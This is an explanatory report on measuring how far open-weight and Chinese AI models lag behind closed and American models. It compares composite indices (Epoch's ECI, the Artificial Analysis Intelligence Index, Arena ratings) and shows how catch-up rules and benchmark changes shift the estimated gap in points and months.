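# How Far Behind Are Open-Weight and Chinese AI Models? Estimates from Composite Indices

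## What a capability gap is and how it is counted in months

A capability gap is the distance between the best AI models of one group and the best of another. The two gaps that get the most attention are between models that anyone can download and models that their developers keep to themselves, and between Chinese and American models. Three organizations published estimates within seven weeks in the spring of 2026. Stanford University's annual AI Index, which came out in mid-April and was reported on by Fortune (2026), described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". On 1 May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind. In late May Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that downloadable models had trailed the rest by an average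 of four months since January.

All three worked from large collections of results. Much of the disagreement goes back to definitions.

### The groups and their frontiers

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through a product such as a chatbot or through a programming interface (API). Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* divides closed models further. Grok 4 Heavy had no public API, GPT-5.1 had one that hid part of the model's output, and Qwen3 Max had one that showed all of it. Gap estimates count all three as closed. An open-weight model may also be less open than the term "open source" suggests, because its developer can keep the training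 data private and attach a licence that restricts use.

A group's frontier is the best score that any of its models has reached up to a given date. It never falls, and it rises in steps as new models beat the previous best. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0 and GPT-5.1, from that November, scored 149.7, so GPT-5.1 did not raise the frontier. The frontier includes only models that outsiders can test. Leading closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems, which is one reason Epoch gives for thinking that its estimate of the gap may be too low.

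### One number per model

The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that very weak models all score near zero on a hard test, very strong models all score near the top of an easy one, and many pairs of models have never taken the same test. A composite index avoids these problems by combining several results into one number per model. There are three common ways to build one.

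The simplest way to build a composite index is to average test scores. Artificial Analysis runs each model through the same evaluations and takes a weighted mean. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index has nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category carries a quarter of the total. Weights differ within a category. A test built on simulated multi-week office projects counts for 15 per cent of the index, and a test of reading long PDF documents counts for 5 per cent. An advantage of averaging is that anyone can trace a change in the index to particular tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 carries 10 per cent, so a model that solves ten percentage points more of its tasks gains one index point. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the weights and replace tests as models master them.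 Older models are then scored on tests that are far too hard for them. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web analysis based on version 4.1 of the index, warns that this makes the ordering of 2023 models noisy.

Averaging works only if every model takes every test. The second method, fitting a statistical scale, does without that. It borrows from item response theory (IRT), which examiners use to compare students who took different papers. Say one student gets 80 per cent on an easy paper and another gets 50 per cent on a hard one. Those two marks can't settle who is better. But if some other students took both papers, their results show how much harder the second paper is, and then both marks fit on one scale. Epoch treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the papers. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.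 For each model Epoch estimates a capability C, and for each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, all at the same time, so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

comes as close as it can to the recorded scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50 per cent. The slope controls how sharply scores climb around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on one (WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test) and about 13 on the other (ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles). Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. There is no top mark, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes. CAISI fits a simpler variant without the slope, working from individual questions and tasks instead of whole benchmarks.

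A model's fitted score can change when the index is refitted, even if the model stays the same. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, has 144.6 points in an Epoch table that ends in December 2025 and 146.5 in the table from May 2026. The method also assumes that one number can represent everything a model can do, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images. An index with more coding in it would have placed them higher, and any other group of models with a speciality would also place higher in an index that gave that speciality more weight.

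The third method uses people's votes instead of an answer key. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before seeing their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the models are anonymous affect the ranking. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two ratings determines how often one model is expected to beat the other. Stanford's AI Index takes its headline gaps from these ratings. The ratings measure which answers people prefer, so a wrong answer can beat a correct one if it is more pleasant to read.

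There is no fixed rate for converting points on one of these scales into points on another, which is a large part of the appeal of counting gaps in months.

### Open against closed, China against America

Comparisons by openness and by country overlap heavily. Epoch AI considers it unsurprising that its estimate of the US–China gap is similar to the open–closed gap, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the American frontier is closed. CAISI's eight-month estimate applies to both comparisons because the model it tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was open-weight and also the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated.

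Not all Chinese models are open-weight. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max only through an API, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 is also closed. Some American models are open-weight, including Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4. The French company Mistral also publishes open-weight models.

A closed Chinese model can make the US–China gap smaller than the open-weight gap. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the AI Index chapter on capabilities, gives Arena ratings for March 2026 in which the American model Claude Opus 4.6 leads both comparisons with 1,503 points. The best open-weight model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,454, a gap of 49 points. The best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, had 1,464, a gap of 39. Dola-Seed-2.0 is closed, and it accounts for the whole difference between the two gaps. In its highlights,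 the chapter describes the open-weight gap as having reopened and the US–China gap as effectively closed.

The overlap between open-weight and Chinese models has not always been this close. When open-weight models came within 7 Arena points of the closed leader in August 2024, Stanford HAI credited releases that included Mistral's Mixtral and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, neither of them Chinese. An average going back to 2023 therefore covers a period when the two comparisons involved quite different models. Meta has since moved toward closed releases. Epoch lists the company's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API.

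### Points and months

On a chart of scores against dates, the score gap is the vertical distance between two groups' frontiers on the same day. The lag is the horizontal distance, or how long ago the leading group reached the trailing group's current score. An invented example shows why the lag is much harder to estimate.

| Date | Best closed score | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 | – |
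| July, year 1 | 110 | – |
| January, year 2 | 120 | – |
| March, year 2 | 120 | 112 |

The score gap in March is clearly 8 points. The lag is harder to determine because the closed frontier jumped from below 112 to above it, and no closed model ever scored exactly 112.

One way to measure the lag is to count from the date the closed frontier passed 112. That was January of year 2, so the lag is two months. We can call this the passing-date count. yaroslavvb writes it as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date any closed model had an equal or higher score. Epoch also estimates lags this way, but allows for uncertainty in the scores.

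Another method, the matched-model count, measures the lag from the release of the closed model whose score is closest to the open model's. The open model's score of 112 is much closer to 110 than to 120, and the closed model that scored 110 came out in July, so the lag is eight months. CAISI reasons this way when it notes that DeepSeek V4 performs similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

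Both figures are correct. The matched-model count starts from the date a closed model first reached a given score, while the passing-date count starts from the date a closed model first exceeded it. The two figures differ by six months because 110 remained the highest score of any model for that long.

A small difference in score can also change the lag by months. Suppose the open-weight model had scored 109. Taken strictly, it has not caught up with July's 110, and because the closed frontier passed 109 in July, even the passing-date count gives eight months. But a single point is well within the error of these indices, and Epoch AI's US–China comparison treats scores within one ECI point of each other as equal. Under that rule, the open-weight model is level with July's model, which the closed frontier surpassed only in January, so the lag drops back to two months. A rule that determines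 when a trailing model has matched an earlier leader is a catch-up rule. In this convenient example, one point of tolerance shortens the lag by six months.

The third method smooths out the steps by fitting a trend line through each group's frontier models and measuring the horizontal distance between the lines. The closed models in the table gain 10 points every six months, so their line crosses 112 about 7.2 months after the first January. An open-weight trend that reaches 112 in March of year 2, 14 months after that January, is then 6.8 months behind. This method depends less on any single release date, but it assumes steady progress, and if the two lines have different slopes, the gap varies with the score at which it is measured. CAISI fitted lines of this kind to American and Chinese frontier models and again found a gap of roughly eight months.

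The lag also depends on the day it is measured. If no better open-weight model appears after March, the passing-date lag grows by a month every month. By September it is eight months, although no model's score has changed, and it stays on that path until a new release cuts it. yaroslavvb measures the lag only on days when an open-weight model sets a new record, which is when the lag is at its low points. Epoch AI measures it for every day in a period and averages the results. If the model with 112 points stays the best open-weight model from March to September, yaroslavvb's method gives two months and Epoch AI's gives about five.

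Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the leading models improve. Ho and colleagues use an early version of the ECI scale, on which the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, from which the researchers infer that the leading developers were probably a few months apart. If the frontier had moved twice as fast, the same 0.2 units would have represented half as much time. A gap can therefore widen in points while the lag in months stays the same, if the leaders speed up.

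In the example, an open-weight model has reached 112, and every way of counting the lag is based on when closed models were at that level. None of these counts is a forecast of how long open-weight developers will need to reach 120, which depends on how fast they improve from here.

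## The Epoch Capabilities Index: three, four, six or seven months

Epoch AI has published three estimates of the gap based on the ECI, ranging from 3.5 to seven months. In October 2025, it put open-weight models an average of 3.5 months behind. Its comparison of Chinese and American models, with data up to December 2025, put the Chinese models seven months behind. In May 2026, it estimated a gap of four months for open-weight models, or six under a stricter rule for catching up. In a 2024 report, written before the index existed, Epoch had put open models about a year behind.

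| Comparison | Period | A trailing model has caught up if | Average lag | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open against closed (October 2025) | January 2023 to October 2025 | the difference is not statistically significant | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (0 to 14) |
| China against US | 2023 to December 2025 | it is within 1 point | 7 months (4 to 14) | – |
| Open against closed (May 2026) | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | it wins in at least 5% of bootstrap samples | 4 months | 8 points (7 to 11) |
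| The same, stricter rule | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | its own score is higher | 6 months | 8 points (7 to 11) |

The figures in brackets are 90 per cent intervals, except for the US–China lag, where they are the smallest and largest gaps in the period. Epoch gives no uncertainty interval for that lag.

### One scale from a mostly empty table

The ECI formula can also be turned round, to give a model's capability C from its score on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

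C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Here p is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the two benchmarks that Epoch AI uses as examples, both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that scores 39 per cent on WeirdML has a capability of about 140, and one that scores 72 per cent on ARC-AGI has a capability of about 150. The index can therefore place the two models about ten points apart even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

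This requires knowing each benchmark's difficulty and slope, which are unknown at the start. They have to be estimated from the same data, using models that took more than one test, like the students who took both papers. If the fit set ARC-AGI's difficulty too low, it would predict ARC-AGI scores that are too high for the models that also took WeirdML, which would reveal the error. Two benchmarks can be linked even if no model took both. A test of middling difficulty can link an easy one from 2020 to a hard one from 2025, provided some models took the easy and middling tests and others took the middling and hard ones.

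Ho and colleagues fitted their version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They excluded models with three scores or fewer. The fit has 255 unknowns (one per model and two per benchmark), or about five scores for each unknown. A standard least-squares routine estimates all the unknowns together by minimising the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves account for 81 per cent of the variation on average.

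The data don't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference C − D. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves them unchanged. So Epoch has to fix the scores of two models by hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, those models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 ECI points. The frontier growth they found, 0.55 units a year, is therefore about 13 ECI points a year.

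Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on it. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" published by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At that rate, a model with an 8-point lead would complete tasks about three times as long.

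The scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. In the October 2025 table, GPT-5 scores 150.00 at its medium reasoning setting and 148.45 at high. More reasoning presumably did not make GPT-5 worse, so a difference of about 1.5 points looks like noise.

### October 2025: three and a half months

For the October estimate, Epoch plotted both frontiers over time and measured the horizontal gap between them at every score where it could. It treated scores as equal if the difference between them was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, therefore counted as matching GPT-4, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Open-weight models had taken 14 months to match GPT-4. Two months later, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only about a month old. The average gap across all measured scores was 3.5 months, which Epoch rounded down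 to three in its headline.

Averaging over scores excludes any score that no open-weight model has reached yet, because it has no horizontal distance. By late October 2025, GPT-5 had been out for more than two months and no open-weight model had come near it on the available scores, but the 3.5-month estimate leaves out that wait. The later estimates are calculated day by day and do include it.

Missing scores were a second problem. Epoch warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because there were too few results to calculate an ECI for two recent open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Epoch expected both to beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, the best open-weight model with a score. In the December 2025 table, however, gpt-oss-120b is below R1, with 139.6 points to 141.8. Epoch was still right that the gap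 was smaller than it looked, because a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 145.3 points.

In the October table, R1 was more than 10 points behind GPT-5. On the December scores, the Qwen model was 5 points behind GPT-5 Pro, the American leader of October 2025. The missing scores had therefore roughly doubled the apparent score gap at the end of the period. They had much less effect on the average lag. Closed models had passed most of the scores between 142 and 145 in March and April 2025, three to four months before the Qwen model came out, and adding a few points with that lag hardly changes an average of 3.5 months.

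### China and the United States: seven months

For each day, Epoch calculates how long ago the top American score was last no higher than the best Chinese score to date, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Epoch excluded the first model from each country, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. The largest gap between the US and China was again the time taken to match GPT-4, which DeepSeek-V2 did in May 2024, after 14 months.

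The smallest gap, four months, is hard to reproduce with this rule. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with 139.3 points. In a table by Epoch AI with nearly identical scores, OpenAI's o1-mini was the American leader with 136.4 until mid-December 2024, when o1 replaced it with 142.3. The American lead over R1's score was therefore only five weeks old when R1 came out, which is the lag by the stated rule. Four months is the time between the releases of o1-mini and R1. Some of the seven-month average may therefore come from counting from the release of the matched model, which gives longer lags.

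The one-point tolerance also matters, at least for the most recent lag. Epoch noted that no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.28, which is 1.48 points below o3's 146.76, so the lag runs from o3's release. If the tolerance were 1.5 points, Qwen3-Max would have counted as level with o3 from its own release on 24 September 2025, and the lag would run from the next American record.

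That record belongs to o3-pro, which came out on 10 June 2025 and scores 148.75 points. Counting o3-pro moves the starting date 55 days later and cuts the lag on 31 December 2025 from 8.5 months to 6.7. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, followed on 9 July with 147.42 points, too low to set a record after o3-pro. If o3-pro were missing from the data, Grok 4 would be the next record and the lag would be 5.7 months. Neither change would affect the seven-month average much. Including o3-pro would lower it by about a week, because only the last three months of a period of more than two years would change.

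Refitting the index has the same effect as loosening the tolerance. In a table that Epoch AI drew from the ECI on 1 September 2026, o3 has 147.06 points and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, has 146.47. That 0.59-point gap means that, under the original one-point rule, a Chinese model had matched o3 before the end of 2025 after all. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also 1.04 points behind o3-pro. If it had scored 0.04 points higher, it would have matched o3-pro too, and the lag would have been counted from GPT-5's release in August.

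### Why the open-weight figure was lower

Epoch wrote that the US–China gap closely resembled the open–closed gap, which seems at odds with the averages of seven months for the first and three months for the second. One reason for the difference is Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. Epoch rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-weight lag was zero for seven weeks, until o1-mini appeared on 12 September.

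Because Meta is American, Llama 3.1-405B did not narrow the gap between Chinese and American models. The best Chinese model that summer was still DeepSeek-V2, about level with GPT-4 and 4.5 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1-405B, on 19 September. It might have counted as level with the American frontier a week earlier, but o1-mini had since raised that frontier by more than six points.

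Seven weeks are only about 5 per cent of the 33 months in the October estimate, however, so one model's brief parity can't explain the difference between an estimate of seven months and one of three. The catch-up rule probably had a larger effect. Llama 3.1-405B had 128.05 points in the October table, almost two points less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counted as level only because the difference was not statistically significant. Under the one-point rule from the US–China analysis, it would not have caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lag would have been about a month on the day of its release and nearly three months by the time o1-mini came out.

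### May 2026: the bootstrap rule

The May estimate also goes day by day, but it replaces the fixed tolerance with a statistical test, the bootstrap, which measures how much a result depends on the particular data used. Epoch draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from its full set, putting each score back after drawing it, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the whole index to the new set, which gives every model a slightly different ECI, and repeats the procedure many times.

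Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it ranks above that leader in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The lag for a given day is the time since the last date on which the leader passed this test.

Models need to be compared within each sample because the whole scale moves from one sample to the next. In the May table, even GPT-5, which defines 150 on the scale, has an interval from 146.4 to 157.6, and most of the other leading models have similarly lopsided intervals. If a sample raises all the strong models by five points, the gaps between them stay the same. Checking only whether the published intervals overlap would therefore show hardly any clear differences among recent models.

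Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 27 January 2026, shows how much the lag can depend on the method of comparison. On the September 2026 scores it has 148.2 points, while GPT-5 has 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro has 150.3. The next record is 153.1, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.5 had passed every model before GPT-5, so its lag is counted from GPT-5's release and is 5.7 months. If it beats GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in one sample out of twenty, but not Gemini 3 Pro, the lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release and is only 2.3 months.

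The 5 per cent rule is very lenient. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with GPT-5 even if the model scores lower in 94 out of 100 samples. The rule makes sense for identifying which leaders the data can't clearly place above the open-weight model, but most readers will take "four months behind" as a best guess. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher than the leader's, the average gap rose to six months.

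Poor data also shorten the lag that tests of this kind measure. The fewer benchmark results a model has, the more its score varies between samples, and the more easily it beats a higher-scoring model in one sample out of twenty. Qwen3-Max has 144.9 points in the May table, with an interval from 139.8 to 159.4. It is closed, so it played no part in the May estimate, but an open-weight model with such an interval could count as level with leaders far above it. If Epoch then ran more tests on that model, the measured lag could grow even if its score stayed the same.

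The published May gap is slightly larger than the October one, as Epoch says, but this is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. The May estimate of four months is well inside the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The October average also covers nearly three years, while the May average covers five months, and the October average leaves out the scores that open-weight models had not reached.

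### Eight points in months

The May estimate can be checked against the speed of the frontier. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch's September 2026 analysis, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points takes

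8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months,

and Epoch's figure is four.

The catch-up rule explains most of the three missing months. Epoch's four-month and six-month estimates use the same days and the same index, so the switch from the 5 per cent test to a plain comparison of scores accounts for two of the three. At 14 points a year, two months equal 2.3 points. In effect, the bootstrap rule treated open-weight models as level with leaders about two points above them, compared with one point in the US–China analysis. Steps in the frontier don't explain the difference, because they can make the lag on a single day much longer or shorter than the score gap would suggest but mostly average out over many days.

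The remaining month is within the margin of error, since the interval for the score gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months. Growth was also not perfectly even, and the rate of 14 points a year comes from a later fit of the index. On the September scores, the average gap for January to May 2026 is about 9 points (nearly eight months) instead of 8, mainly because GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7 while the scores of the best open-weight models stayed roughly the same.

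Another of Epoch's comparisons also suggests a longer lag. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The October figures are even less consistent. The seven-point gap corresponds to six months of progress at the recent rate and 14 months at the older one, but Epoch reported a lag of 3.5 months. The significance rule again shortens the lag, as does omitting scores that no open-weight model had reached. Missing results for recent open-weight models also made the score gap too large.

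Six or seven months is the better reading of the May data for someone who wants to know how long ago closed models were about as good as today's best open-weight model. Four months is closer to a lower bound.

### What could bias the index

Epoch says its May estimate may be too low, both because closed developers hold back stronger models and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. The gap between benchmarks is plausibly due to open-weight developers tuning their models harder to the public tests.

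The sources of the scores are another weak point. Some scores come from developers, who can choose to report only the tests on which their models did well. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores regardless of how well a model did. External results also come from different test setups. A model's score can depend on the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computing allowed per question, and the ECI does not adjust for these differences.

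The choice of benchmarks acts as a hidden weighting. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in the fit, with no change to the questions. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which favours models strong in those subjects.

Most models fail nearly all the questions on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so these benchmarks have few good scores, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates how hard they are. The leading models' scores depend heavily on these benchmarks. This may partly explain why their scores shift when new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro's score shifted this way over the summer of 2026, but Epoch has not traced that change to particular benchmarks.

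The ECI also still omits some models. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks, and Epoch's current method also requires four of its scores to lie between 10 and 90 per cent, the range in which a benchmark can be used to tell models apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026 but still had no ECI score in the May table. This omission did no harm, because the model later scored 149.2, below the 151.0 of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier.

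Epoch's methodology now describes a Bayesian fit, which draws plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of resampling the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw, so the intervals no longer include movements of the whole scale. A future gap estimate could apply the 5 per cent rule to these draws, but it might not give the same lag as the bootstrap did.

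### After May 2026

The May figure is the most recent estimate of the general gap that appears in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject. The September 2026 table allows a rough update for China. Its best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was released on 16 July and scores 157.3 points. That is about 5 points below the American frontier of 162.5, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set in June.

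American models passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6. Kimi K3 was therefore 4.4 months behind when it came out. Dividing 5.2 points by 14 points a year also gives 4.4 months. By 1 September, with no better Chinese model in the table, the lag had grown to 5.9 months.

The one-point tolerance makes no difference here, but a slightly larger one would. Kimi K3 is 1.22 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so a tolerance of 1.25 would move the starting date to 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and cut the lag at release to 2.8 months. Epoch's bootstrap test could well give a similar result, since the 1.22-point gap is smaller than the gap of about two points that the test allowed in May.

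The best closed models continued to improve in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 points, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first. Kimi K3's score from the summer is about 9 points below Gemini 4 Argon's. Newer open-weight models have come out since, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch has published a lag for GLM-5.3 only in cybersecurity, where Lee and Barry (2026) used a separate index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

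## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: gaps in points and in months

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open-weight models were 6 points behind the best closed model at the end of April 2026. Seven weeks later they were 16 points behind, and a day later they were 9 behind. By October the gap had shrunk to 3 points, and then it jumped to 12. New models caused some of these swings, but Artificial Analysis also changed the tests in the index four times between April and October, and those changes moved the gap at least as much.

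| Date | Version | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| 30 April 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, 44 | 16 |
| 17 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| Before 27 October 2026 | 4.3 | – | – | 3 |
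| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |

### What a point is worth

Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, so developers can't pick which results count. Most tests give a percentage that can go straight into the weighted average, but a few give a chess-style rating that must be converted first. For AA-Briefcase, which uses simulated office projects, the firm subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. The test has a weight of 15 per cent, so a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index.

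A gain of five percentage points on a test adds the same amount to an average whatever the starting score, but on a fitted scale like Epoch's its value depends on where it starts. With Epoch's estimated slope for ARC-AGI, going from 50 to 55 per cent takes about 1 extra ECI point, and going from 90 to 95 per cent takes about 3.6. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) criticises average accuracy for ignoring such differences between test items.

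This matters for gaps because two models get similar scores on a test that is too easy or too hard for both, which narrows the gap between their averages. Suppose two models are 8 ECI points apart, which was Epoch's estimate of the open–closed gap in May. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty halfway between them, they would score about 70 and 30 per cent. If the test were 20 ECI points easier, they would score 99 and 97 per cent. At a weight of 10 per cent, the first test adds 4 points to the gap in the average and the easier one adds 0.3. Replacing the easier test with the first would therefore widen the gap by almost 4 points with no change in either model.

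A lag in months is less exposed to this because it depends only on which models scored higher and when they came out. Stretching part of the scale doesn't affect it unless the order changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices fall for a given quality of model, shows how much the spacing between scores can change when the order barely does. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have trained on hardly affected the ranking (the agreement was 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with an original estimate of a 0.73 fall.

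### Under three months, on seven academic tests

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), a report on China for the second quarter of that year, put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. The best Chinese model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 68 points, and the highest American score in the report's comparison of companies was 70. The report names OpenAI's o3 as the overall leader, and o3 was six weeks old when DeepSeek released the new R1. American models had therefore passed 68 points at least six weeks earlier, which puts the lag between six weeks and three months.

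The firm had estimated some of the other Chinese scores from company claims, including those for Baidu's and Tencent's reasoning models. It had tested R1 itself, so the 2025 figure doesn't depend on those estimates, but the figure of "more than a year" for earlier models may.

The choice of tests is a bigger limitation. All seven were academic: general knowledge, graduate-level science, expert questions from many fields, two sets of coding problems and two of mathematics. None required a model to work as an agent, using tools over many steps to finish a job. The firm has since removed all seven from the index, and the current version includes a revised form of only one, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

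### Version 4.0: harder tests and a lower top score

Version 4.0 of the index, from January 2026, dropped three tests that leading models had nearly mastered. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 had scored 97 per cent on one, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Gemini 3 Pro 90 per cent on another, a general knowledge test. The new version replaced them with GDPval-AA, in which models produce office documents; a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers; and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems.

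Just before the change to version 4.0, Aigazine listed Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in first place with 73 points. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, had scored 67 on the old version in November 2025, so the gap was at most 6 points. On version 4.0, GPT-5.2 scored 51 and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, scored 42. The gap grew to 9 points even though scores were much lower, and the best open-weight score fell from at least 92 per cent of the leader's to 82 per cent.

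GDPval-AA was one cause. GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1,428 on it and GLM-4.7 had 1,185. With that difference, the judge should prefer GPT-5.2's work about 80 per cent of the time. CritPt contributed much less at first because it was too hard for all the models. GPT-5.2 had the top score, 11.6 per cent, so no model could trail it by more than 11.6 points. By April the gap on CritPt had widened, with GPT-5.5 at 27 per cent and the three best open-weight models between 4 and 12.

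Even so, the overall gap shrank that spring. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that, as of 30 April, MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, and Kimi K2.6 each scored 54 points, against 60 for GPT-5.5. It puts the gap a year earlier at about 13 points, with the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 at 22 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35.

Those two older scores come from tests that did not exist when the models came out, and the new tests changed the ranking. On the academic tests of 2025, the original DeepSeek-R1 had 60 points, well above the March version of V3. On version 4.0, V3 is the best open-weight model of the time, so it must score above R1. The fall from 13 points to 6 therefore fairly describes progress on the tests of January 2026, but anyone looking at the index in April 2025 would have picked a different pair of models.

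### Version 4.1: the same models, further apart

The clearest evidence for the effect of the tests comes from June, because the firm published scores for the same models before and after it changed the index. On 30 April, GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 6 points. On version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 16 June, it led by 12 points, 55 to 43. Its lead over MiMo V2.5 Pro grew from 6 points to 13, and its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro from 8 to 11.

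The firm had removed a saturated instruction-following test, replaced two agent tests with harder ones and upgraded GDPval-AA, which now made up 20 per cent of the index. Agent tests rose from 25 to 34 per cent of the index. The rest of the 16-point gap in the table came from a new model, Claude Fable 5, which was 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 but unavailable to customers at the time. Among closed models that were available, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 56 points, which made the gap 12 points.

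One day later, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and cut the gap to 9 points, or 5 counting only available models. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model gained 16 percentage points over its predecessor on CritPt, a physics test, and 16 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Because the index gives the two tests different weights, the CritPt gain added 1 point to the model's index score and the Terminal-Bench gain added 2.6.

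Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its August switch to newer models for grading answers raised scores slightly but left the ranking largely unchanged.

### From points to months

Scores from different versions can't go on the same chart, so yaroslavvb uses version 4.1 scores for every model. Of the 324 open-weight models in the data, 23 beat all the open-weight models before them, and each gets a passing-date lag.

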